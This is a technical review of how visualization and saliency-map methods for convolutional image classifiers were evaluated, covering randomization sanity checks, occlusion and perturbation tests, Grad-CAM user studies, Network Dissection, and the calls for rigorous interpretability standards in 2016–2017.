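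Guided backpropagation can therefore roughly redraw a photograph using a network with random weights, whichever class the researcher chooses. Doubling the contrast of a patch would not change which filters respond, so this calculation recovers the pattern of each patch but not its original contrast.

The number of filters needed grows with the number of pixels each filter covers. For a filter of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours, Nie and colleagues estimated that on the order of 1,000 filters would be enough for an error below 0.1. They tested the theory on a photograph of a tabby cat, using a random convolutional network with 256 filters. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat, while deconvolution and gradients produced noise.

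All three methods produced noise in a network whose hidden units each took the whole photograph as input. Nie and colleagues shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 such units, but still got a worse picture than from a convolutional network with 64 filters. The clear pictures therefore depend on small filters as well as on the rectifier rule.

Adding pooling to the random convolutional network made the deconvnet reproduce the cat too. Pooling keeps the largest value in a neighbourhood, which usually comes from an active filter, so the recorded switches leave out most of the inactive filters. This selection is imperfect, which may explain the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures. Nie and colleagues also tested VGG-16, a deeper network with 16 layers of weights. When its weights were random, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation again reproduced the photograph, and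 the gradient again gave noise.

### What training adds to the pictures

A trained network's filters are not random, and Nie and colleagues accepted that training affects the pictures. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges tend to disappear. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. In a trained VGG-16, the result is a partial copy of the photograph, often with a clear object and little background.

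To separate the effects of different layers, they kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and randomized the weights above it. Guided backpropagation removed more of the background when more convolutional layers kept their trained weights. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, randomizing the last, fully connected layers made almost no difference. The pictures therefore contain some information about what the convolutional layers let through, but very little about how the last layers turn it into a class.

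Nie and colleagues' explanation for trained networks has a weak step. They inferred that two units in the first fully connected layer would give almost the same backward picture because the histograms of their incoming weights looked alike. But two units can have the same collection of weights attached to different inputs, so similar histograms don't establish that the pictures would be similar. The experiments are stronger evidence that the pictures don't depend on the class.

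In one of these, they took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, used each to make pictures for two randomly chosen classes, and measured the distance between the two pictures. The distances were much larger for saliency maps than for the other methods. This agrees with the claim that saliency maps depend on the class, but the same gap appeared in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the class labels mean nothing. Some of the distance must therefore come from noise.

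They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed a lot, while the other two pictures stayed almost the same. A picture that barely changes when the label does cannot explain much about why the network chose that label. The change in the saliency map is harder to interpret, because noisy maps might change after any small disturbance. Testing a random disturbance of the same size that left the label as "panda" would have helped to show whether the map changed because the label did.

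### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of comparison into a general test. If a method explains a trained network, its picture should change when random weights replace the learned ones. In the main version of the test, they randomized the layers cumulatively, from the one nearest the output down to the first. In another, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

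They randomized Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Besides the gradient and guided backpropagation, they tested Selvaraju and colleagues' method, Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions by combining the channels of the last convolutional layer. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that coarse map by a guided backpropagation picture to add detail.

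Adebayo and colleagues used four measures to compare the maps before and after randomization. Two are rank correlations, one on absolute values and one on signed values, which measure how well the pixels keep their order of importance. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random ones and got average similarities very close to zero.

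The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the pictures from these two methods did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers they randomized. The results of Nie and colleagues support a weaker claim, since a trained VGG-16 removed background that a random one kept. But both studies found that a clear object can appear in a guided picture whether or not the network has learned to recognize it.

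Two other methods, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients works similarly but averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph. With either method, a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several stages of Inception v3. The correlation also stayed high when signs were ignored, but it fell to zero almost immediately when they were kept.

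For example, if randomization changes the values of three pixels from (3, −2, 1) to (−3, 2, 1), their order by absolute value stays the same, but the pixel with the highest signed value now has the lowest, and vice versa. If the signs of thousands of pixels changed at random, the signed correlation would be near zero, but a viewer looking only at brightness would still see a bird. The effect is especially strong on handwritten digits because the background pixels are zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes them whatever the gradient is, and the shape of the digit remains.

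### Random labels and edge detectors

In the other main test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained each network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. The networks could only memorize these labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. A method that explains how images relate to their true labels should give a different picture for such a network than for one trained on the true labels.

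Saliency maps changed substantially in this test. Guided backpropagation pictures also changed visibly, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Someone who saw only the picture from the network trained on shuffled labels could easily have accepted it as a reasonable explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. The output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, which had failed the randomization test. An edge detector can also outline features that seem relevant to the label, such as a bird's beak, and a viewer who expects an explanation may mistake the outline for one.

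They traced the edges to the structure of convolutional networks by analysing a network with one random 3 by 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. The same positions are active throughout an area of uniform brightness, so the gradient there is constant. The pattern of active positions changes at an edge, which changes the gradient, so the gradient outlines objects even though the network is untrained.

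Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that people find such pictures convincing partly because edges also attract human attention. A map that emphasizes edges will tend to match what a person would have pointed out, whether or not it reflects the network. They cite Kindermans and colleagues' separate test with shifted inputs as further evidence that many saliency methods are unreliable.

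Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. They then replaced all of the network's weights with random numbers and applied the method again. The two pictures were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor looking at either would see the outlines of the bones but could not tell whether the network had learned to estimate age.

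### Does the test depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agreed that an explanation should depend on the network but questioned whether these experiments had shown that guided backpropagation's explanations do not. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map for a trained network would highlight the digit, and a random network might also respond mostly to the digit. The two maps could then look alike even if the method were faithful to both networks.

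Yona and Greenfeld described this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use for the test. If every image contains one centred object, the images themselves can make the maps similar. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of what is visible.

In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell half digits from whole ones. Its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for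 the second.

They also made pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon. One photograph in each pair came from a fixed group of five classes, including espresso, that the network had to label, and the other came from five classes it had to ignore. The trained network was right about 77 per cent of the time. Both methods highlighted only the espresso when applied to this network, but they highlighted both photographs when applied to a random network or one that had not been trained on the pairs.

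These tasks are useful because the researchers know which part of the image matters. Yona and Greenfeld showed the result with example maps that readers judge by eye, so it does not establish how often the methods succeed. But even a few clear cases contradict the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of what a network has learned.

Yona and Greenfeld's results do not contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that the pictures hardly depend on the chosen unit. Yona and Greenfeld compared differently trained networks, while Mahendran and Vedaldi chose different units in the same network. Guided backpropagation could remove the baboon because the trained convolutional layers no longer respond to it, and still give nearly the same picture for every class. That would remain a serious limitation for a researcher who wants to know what a particular unit detects.

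### Noise can pass the test

A picture can change completely without containing any information. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, showed that this affects SSIM in particular. Part of the index compares how two patches vary together. Leaving out a small constant, that part is

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

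where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches and σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the result is 0.5. For two patches of unrelated noise the covariance is about 0, and so is the result. A method that drew fresh static every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score for being sensitive to randomization. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so their good scores may partly reflect this.

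Binder and colleagues also argued that an accurate picture should sometimes change little after randomization. Randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so an accurate picture should leave out the lake both before and after randomization. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

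Large activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose 100 activations are each at least ten times as large as any of 100 others, and both groups feed a unit through random weights. Binder and colleagues proved that if the large group's total is positive, the small group's total has at most about a 3 per cent chance of matching or exceeding it. The brightest regions in the last unchanged layer will therefore usually dominate the picture.

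Their experiments produced a quite different ranking from the randomization test. They blurred the regions that each method had marked as most important in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the network's prediction fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. Some of the same researchers had helped to develop LRP, which is a reason for others to repeat the comparison, though it does not affect the argument about noise.

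Guided backpropagation can do well in this blurring test even if its output does not depend on the chosen class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and blurring that object will usually lower the score of the predicted class, so a method that finds the main object will do well. A photograph containing both a cat and a dog would be more revealing. If a method marks the same regions for both classes, blurring them cannot separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog".

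Binder and colleagues acknowledged that blurring also gives the network unnatural images and that other ways of covering a region would give different numbers. They still recommended using the randomization test to check whether randomization affects a picture at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

Researchers continue to use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of an image classifier called HiT. It randomizes the layers from the output downwards and measures two kinds of correlation between the resulting maps and the originals. The maps changed greatly once all the blocks were random. By Binder and colleagues' standard, this is evidence that HiT's maps depend on its weights, but not that they are better than the maps of another method that also passes.

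## Tests used at the time that did not rest on appearance

Researchers of the period also ran tests that did not depend on how a picture looked. They covered parts of photographs and recorded how the network responded, compared maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects, and paid crowd workers to name what the photographs that most activated a unit had in common. Nguyen and colleagues also ran experiments with altered photographs on their generator. A good score in such a test may be evidence of faithfulness or only of plausibility, depending on what the test compares the picture with.

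### Better classifiers

Zeiler and Fergus used their visualizations to choose a change to AlexNet, then measured its effect on classification error. They shrank the first-layer filters and sampled the image more finely, trained the new network on ImageNet, and compared it with their own copy of AlexNet. The top-5 error, which is the share of photographs whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent on the validation photographs. A combination of six networks reached 14.8 per cent on the test photographs, which they described as the best published result on that dataset.

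Zeiler and Fergus also restored many connections in the middle layers that AlexNet's designers had left out when they split the network between two graphics processors. They did not report an error rate for the first-layer changes alone, so part of the improvement may come from the extra connections. Widening the middle layers, a change they did not justify with a visualization, lowered the error by another half a percentage point.

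Even if the first-layer changes produced the whole improvement, this would only show that the pictures prompted a good idea. Finer sampling preserves more of the image, so it might have helped whatever the pictures looked like. A researcher could test the pictures themselves by feeding AlexNet images of stripes of known widths and checking whether its second layer responds to fine stripes as it does to coarse ones, which the artefacts in the pictures implied.

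Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM in a similar way. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other images from the search engine but got only 82 per cent right in a later test. The Grad-CAM maps showed that the network was using faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network got 90 per cent right on a more balanced test set.

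In this case, the first network's errors were also evidence that the maps were right, because it had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. A list of those errors could have revealed the bias without any maps.

### Finding the object

Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, which required a box around the object as well as its class. A saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it as a starting point for a program that separates regions by colour. The program estimated the object's colours from the most salient 5 per cent of pixels and the background's colours from the least salient 30 per cent. They drew a box around the largest connected region of object pixels and repeated this for the network's top five predicted classes.

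Simonyan and colleagues' method had a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent in locating objects, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had learned from boxes drawn by people. Their network had learned only from class labels, yet it did better than their entry from the year before, which had used boxes and had an error of 50.0 per cent. Some of the errors came from misclassified photographs rather than badly placed boxes. The result shows that the gradient contains useful information about where an object is, but the colour segmentation program also contributed, and they did not report a score without it.

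Selvaraju and colleagues later compared several methods on VGG-16. Boxes from Grad-CAM had a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent, and boxes from the gradient had 51.5 per cent. They also used the "pointing game", which checks whether the brightest point of a map for a given class lies on an object of that class. In their version, a method also scored a hit if its map stayed faint for a class that the network had predicted but the photograph did not contain. Grad-CAM scored 70.6 per cent, and c-MWP, an earlier method, scored 60.3 per cent.

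All of these scores measure agreement with human labels, so they measure plausibility. If a network recognizes dumbbells partly by the arm that lifts them, a faithful map should mark the arm. The box around the marked region would then be too large, and the challenge could count it as an error. A map that left out the arm would score better, even though it would show the researcher less of what the network uses.

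Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, made the same point with a handwritten 3. A map that marks every pen stroke outlines the digit accurately but does not explain why the network didn't classify it as an 8 or a 9. The empty space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke, is part of the evidence. They warned that a map shows the basis for the classifier's decision, which need not match human intuition or lie on the object.

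### Covering parts of a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network recognized objects or only the objects' surroundings by moving a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activation of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They published the results for three photographs.

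"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks", by Zeiler and Fergus, tested a network by covering different parts of an image with a gray square. In a photo of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face greatly reduced the probability of "Pomeranian". If the square covered the face but not a nearby ball, the network's best guess became "tennis ball". Covering the face also reduced the activation of the layer 5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photo. The deconvnet picture for that channel had shown the face, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded that this agreement validated their other deconvnet pictures as well.

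The occlusion test examined only one channel in each of three photographs, which is little evidence for the conclusion drawn from it. Covering the face was a good test because the channel's activation could have stayed high. But repeating the test for several channels on the same photograph would have been more informative. Mahendran and Vedaldi later found that pictures made by working backward from a unit barely change with the choice of unit, so a second channel might have had much the same picture while responding to a different part of the scene.

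The other two photographs showed that a correct picture of a channel may not explain the network's decision. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel reduced the probability of the correct class most. In the third photograph, the strongest channel responded to human faces, but the classification depended on a dog.

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network treats the same part of different dogs similarly. They covered the left eye, the right eye, the nose or a random area in five photographs of dogs, and recorded which activations rose and which fell. They then scored how often these changes disagreed between dogs, which did not require anyone to judge a picture. In the fifth layer, the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye, 0.079 for the nose and 0.107 for random areas, so covering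 an eye had a more consistent effect than covering the nose or a random area. The difference had almost disappeared by the seventh layer, and five dogs are a small sample.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, made occlusion more systematic. For each photograph that strongly activated a unit, they produced about 5,000 copies, each with a small patch of random pixels in a different place. They measured the region to which the unit responds by recording how much each patch changed the activation. In the last pooling layer of a network trained on scenes, this region was on average 72 pixels wide, although the network's design allows up to 195.

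They also removed objects from photographs one at a time until the network got the scene wrong, each time choosing the object whose removal least lowered the score of the correct class. The bed remained in 87 per cent of bedrooms, the wall in 28 per cent and a window in 21 per cent. These figures show which objects the network needs to recognize a bedroom, which a picture of a "bedroom" unit cannot show.

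### Region perturbation

Samek and colleagues turned occlusion into a score for comparing methods. They believed that nobody had previously asked how to measure the quality of such maps objectively. Their test divides a photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranks the squares by their importance in the map. It then replaces the squares with random pixels, starting with the most important, and records the class score f after each step. The result is the average drop over L steps, also averaged over all photographs:

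AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · average of Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original photograph and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photograph after k replacements. If the class score starts at 10 and falls to 7, 5 and 4 over three steps, the drops from the starting score are 0, 3, 5 and 6, which average 3.5. If replacing squares in a random order gives scores of 9, 8 and 7, the average drop is 1.5. The regions the map ranks highest therefore affect the score more than randomly chosen ones.

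Samek and colleagues compared saliency maps, the deconvnet and LRP on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. LRP passes the class score down through the layers and gives each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. The researchers replaced 100 squares in each photograph, or 15.7 per cent of the image, in the order each method ranked them, and measured how far the class score fell. LRP's order produced the largest drops on all three collections, and the deconvnet's came second. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, saliency maps did worse than a random order.

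Co-author Sebastian Bach had also led the work that introduced LRP, so the comparison was not independent. But the test does not use LRP's rule for sharing out the score, and another group could repeat it with any method. The ranking also agreed with how the maps looked, since the saliency maps for the scene photographs seemed close to random.

Saliency maps may be faithful despite their poor result. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to each pixel, whereas replacing a square with random values is a large change. A map can therefore be exactly right about small changes and still be useless for predicting the effect of a large one. Samek and colleagues acknowledged that saliency maps measure something slightly different.

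Another criterion was that a good map should be simple, with simplicity measured by the size of the image file. On ImageNet photographs, the average PNG file was 154 kilobytes for LRP, 164 for the deconvnet and 177 for saliency maps. This measure is objective in that anyone would get the same numbers, but a map with a single dot in the middle of every photograph would produce an even smaller file. Simple maps are easier to read, but they would misrepresent a network that relies on scattered evidence.

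Perturbation tests are meant to measure faithfulness, since they compare the map with the network's own behaviour. Their main weakness is that a photograph with squares of random pixels, or with a grey square over a dog's face, is unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a drop in performance may come from these artefacts rather than from the lost information. It proposes a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the pixels that a method marks as important, trains a new network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it, and measures how far accuracy falls.

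Retraining takes a lot of compute, since the test trains five networks for each combination of method and amount of removal. It also measures the accuracy of a new network, not the one being explained. If two regions contain the same information, the new network can learn to use whichever remains, so its accuracy may not fall even if the original relied on the one removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone, because the scores partly depend on the structure of the data and on how rough or smooth a map is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers retraining one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar images.

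### The Grad-CAM studies

Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated their Grad-CAM maps with both human participants and occlusion. They also tested the more detailed Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all positions, then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero.

In their first study, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, such as a horse and a person, and made a visualization for each kind. They showed 360 visualizations to 43 crowd workers and asked which of the two objects each one depicted, collecting nine answers per visualization. In a second study, 54 workers saw visualizations from AlexNet and from the more accurate VGG-16 and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. Both networks had classified every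 photograph in this study correctly, so the workers could not judge the networks by their predictions.

For the third test, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and recorded the change in the network's score. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each map's values for the same patches. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean that they had no relationship.

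| Method | Workers named the right object | Rating in favour of VGG-16 | Correlation with occlusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deconvnet | 53.33% | – | – |
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | 1.00 | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | 0.254 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% | 1.27 | 0.261 |

If the workers had only two answers to choose from, guessing would be right half the time. A method that draws the same object whichever class the researcher chooses would also score about 50 per cent, because its picture would be right for one class and wrong for the other. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both scored close to that, which agrees with what Mahendran and Vedaldi found when they changed the unit. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that the deconvnet did better than guided backpropagation, although guided backpropagation is "more aesthetically pleasing". They believed they were the first to measure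 this difference. Their result is direct evidence from the period that the better-looking picture told viewers less about the class.

Guided Grad-CAM's 61 per cent is an improvement, but workers still gave the wrong answer almost four times in ten. Even a perfect score would not show whether the network had used the named object, because a program could cut out that object without running the network and let people answer correctly every time.

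The reliability ratings are harder to interpret. Workers could identify the better network from the pictures, even with guided backpropagation, but they may have preferred whichever network gave cleaner pictures. VGG-16 uses smaller filters than AlexNet, and Nie and colleagues found that small filters help guided backpropagation produce a clear copy of the photograph, even in an untrained network. Because the study compared only two networks, it cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of design.

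The correlation with occlusion comes closest to measuring faithfulness, and Selvaraju and colleagues presented it as their test of faithfulness. Grad-CAM did better than the three other methods they compared, which scored between 0.168 and 0.220. The finely detailed Guided Grad-CAM scored highest, so coarse maps do not seem to have an advantage, even though occlusion with patches also gives a coarse map. All the correlations are low, however, either because the maps miss much of what matters to the network or because covering patches is a poor reference. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

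In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues took a network that answers questions about images and correlated its Grad-CAM maps with maps of where people had looked to answer the same questions. The correlation over 1,374 question-image pairs was 0.136. The statistic is the same kind as before, but this comparison with human attention measures plausibility, whereas the comparison with the network's response to occlusion tests faithfulness.

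### Counting what units detect

A hidden unit can be tested by treating it as a detector and counting its mistakes. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) did this in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, for a network trained on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos. The best unit separated faces from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy on 37,000 test images. Always answering "no face" would have been right 64.8 per cent of the time, and the best of 100,000 simple filters reached 74 per cent. When they removed images with faces from the training data, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent. They chose the unit and its threshold using the test images, so the 81.7 per cent figure is somewhat optimistic, but they chose the filters in the same way. They also synthesized a face-like image for the unit, but the unit's error rate of about 18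 per cent could not be seen from that image.

Le and colleagues had decided in advance to look for faces. Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to identify what each unit detected in two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 205 types of scene. For each unit, workers saw the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly. They named a common theme in their own words, marked the regions that did not fit, and classified the theme as, for example, a colour, texture, object part or object. Each set included three images that did not activate the unit, and workers had to reject these before they could submit their answers.

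Zhou and colleagues defined a unit's precision as the share of fitting regions. In each layer, about 60 per cent of units had a precision above 75 per cent. The scene network had more units that detected objects, although it was trained without object labels. Its last pooling layer included 15 units that detected buildings and six that detected different types of lamp, but 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects.

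The workers had no stake in the method, unlike researchers who judged their own pictures in other papers. However, they were still looking for a theme, and Szegedy and colleagues had found themes for random directions too. Zhou and colleagues did not ask workers to name themes for random directions as a comparison, but they did have some evidence that the objects mattered to the network. The number of units for each object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most useful one for recognizing a type of scene (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54).

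Precision also doesn't measure how many objects a unit misses. If a collection contains 1,000 lamps and 50 of a unit's top 60 regions show lamps, the precision is 83 per cent. But the unit has picked out only 5 per cent of the lamps, and the other 950 may activate it no more than chairs do. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested about 5,200 AlexNet units on more than 700,000 correctly classified photographs. They found that precision was misleadingly high, and that the most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. They compared units with whole ImageNet classes, and wheels occur in several classes, so a good wheel detector would also do badly in their test. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against calling a unit a "bus detector" than against calling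 it a "wheel detector".

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the crowd workers' free choice of words with a fixed set of labels. They complained that visualizations reduce a network to images "which themselves must be interpreted". They assembled a collection called Broden, in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and a program had given each pixel one of eleven colour names. For each unit k, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all image positions. They enlarged the activation grid to the size of the image, marked the area M above the threshold, and compared it with the area L that has the label for a concept c:

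IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The score, called intersection over union, is the area in both the unit's mask (M) and the concept's labeled region (L), divided by the area in at least one of them, with each area summed over all relevant images. If a unit marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 200, and 60 are in both, the score is 60/240, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its highest score for any concept was above 0.04.

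This threshold is low. A unit that marks 100 pixels and shares 11 of them with a concept that covers 160 would pass, with 89 per cent of its marked area in the wrong place. But the scoring rule also caps the score. If a concept covers 10 per cent of the total area and the unit marks only 0.5 per cent, the score cannot exceed 0.05, even if every marked pixel is correct. A low score can therefore mean either a poor match or a concept that covers far more area than the unit marks. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks they compared. Gale and colleagues later examined a few of the units classed as object detectors by this method and again found many misses and false alarms.

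Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human judgement, using only units for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description. In the fifth convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82 per cent of the human labels but only 37 per cent of the automatic ones, because the Broden dataset had few suitable words for simple patterns.

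In their most important experiment, Bau and colleagues tested the claim by Szegedy and colleagues that single units are no better than random directions. If one unit responds to wheels and another to grass, rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives one direction that adds the two activations and another that subtracts them. No information is lost, since the next layer could undo the rotation, but neither direction stands for wheels alone. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the number of different concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same. It fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

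Counting matches with labelled concepts revealed a large difference that Szegedy and colleagues had missed by visual comparison, though the two studies used differently trained networks. The rotation also provides the baseline that the crowd-naming study lacked.

Other results from Network Dissection conflict with conclusions that researchers had drawn from clear pictures. Among the networks that Bau and colleagues compared, a 152-layer ResNet had the most concept detectors and AlexNet the fewest, but the generator of Nguyen and colleagues had produced worse pictures for a 50-layer ResNet than for CaffeNet. Although the generator pictures mostly showed output units and the detectors are hidden units, the contrast makes it less likely that ResNet's pictures were poor because its units were hard to interpret. Bau and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a training technique, raised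 accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but considerably reduced the number of detectors, so interpretability and accuracy need to be measured separately.

Network Dissection measures a unit's responses to photographs, so it can reveal mistakes that a synthesized picture would not show. The hypothetical unit that responds to yellow and black stripes would also respond to striped things that are not buses, which would lower its score for "bus". However, the method can only find concepts labeled in Broden. A unit that responds to fine static would get no label, even if it responded consistently and the network relied on it heavily. A high score also does not prove that later layers use the unit for the concept in its label. To test that, a researcher would have to switch the unit off and see which classes the network then gets wrong.

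## The 2016–2017 arguments for rigorous evaluation

Researchers who tested their visualizations chose the tests themselves, and the field had no shared standard for what a picture had to establish before a paper could call it an explanation. As late as 2018, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* described empirical studies of these networks as largely limited to visualizations. Several papers from 2016 and 2017 argued for stricter standards. Some concern machine learning in general and hardly mention visualizations, while others examine specific visualization methods.

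### A word without an agreed meaning

Papers regularly claimed that a model was interpretable without saying what that meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considered whether everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or whether the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". To decide, he looked at why researchers wanted interpretable models and which properties they thought made a model interpretable.

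Researchers wanted interpretable models for reasons that included trust, fairness and the search for causes, and these reasons place different requirements on a model. If trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a good record of predictions is enough, but such a record cannot rule out racial bias. Some researchers used "interpretability" to mean transparency, for instance that a person could work through the model's whole calculation. Others meant post-hoc explanations, which give information about a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. Lipton concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas, and he counted visualizations and saliency maps among the post-hoc explanations.

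He builds on this distinction to warn about post-hoc explanations, which need not describe the process that produced the decision. Researchers who develop them to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible explanations". People already give such explanations, as when admissions officers cite "leadership" to explain decisions that really reflect racial discrimination.

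Lipton wrote only a few paragraphs about vision. He thought images like those in *Inceptionism* could give clues to what a network had learned, and that dog faces appeared in them probably because the training images included many animals. He warned that moving a single pixel might give a very different saliency map, though he reported no experiment on this. He did not discuss how researchers chose priors or settings, but his warning is relevant to the random search by Yosinski and colleagues, who kept four of 300 combinations based on how the images looked. That procedure risks selecting misleading images, but his warning does not establish that the four are misleading, since an image chosen for its appearance can still be faithful.

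The charge of quasi-science is also too broad for some of the vision papers. Even if researchers use a word in many ways, a particular paper can use it precisely, as Zhou and colleagues did when they counted how many image regions fitted a unit's theme. Lipton allowed for this when he asked every paper to fix a definition and, for post-hoc explanations, to state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. A claim to have made the most interpretable images so far meets neither requirement.

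### The argument from incomplete problem statements

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim described two common ways of evaluating interpretability. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few non-zero weights, and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches largely relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it".

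Doshi-Velez and Kim did not dismiss intuitive judgments of interpretability. People are the right test subjects for interpretability, so a method that seems understandable to them has passed a first test. But these judgments cannot settle whether two models in the same class are equally interpretable, or whether a doctor and a scientist need the same kind of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited none of the papers on synthesized images or backward projections, so their criticism applies to those papers' images only indirectly. Still, if two viewers disagree about which of two such images is more interpretable, they have no measurement to settle the disagreement.

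Their case for explanations has four steps:

1. People want more from a system than accurate predictions. They may also want it to be safe or fair.
2. Nobody can state some of these requirements completely, or test a complex system in every situation.
3. If people can see the system's reasons, they can judge whether those reasons are sound, even by standards they had not written down.
4. Explanations are therefore useful where the problem statement is incomplete. They are unnecessary where mistakes have no serious consequences or where people have studied the problem well enough to trust the system.

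Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain a missile's estimated position is, but they cannot make such a calculation for a requirement that nobody thought to include.

The dumbbell pictures in *Inceptionism* are a good example. Training rewarded the network for giving the right label, which didn't require it to recognize a dumbbell without an arm. The pictures revealed this gap by showing dumbbells with arms attached. By this argument, a good picture reveals such gaps, and how recognizable a picture is is a poor guide to whether it does so.

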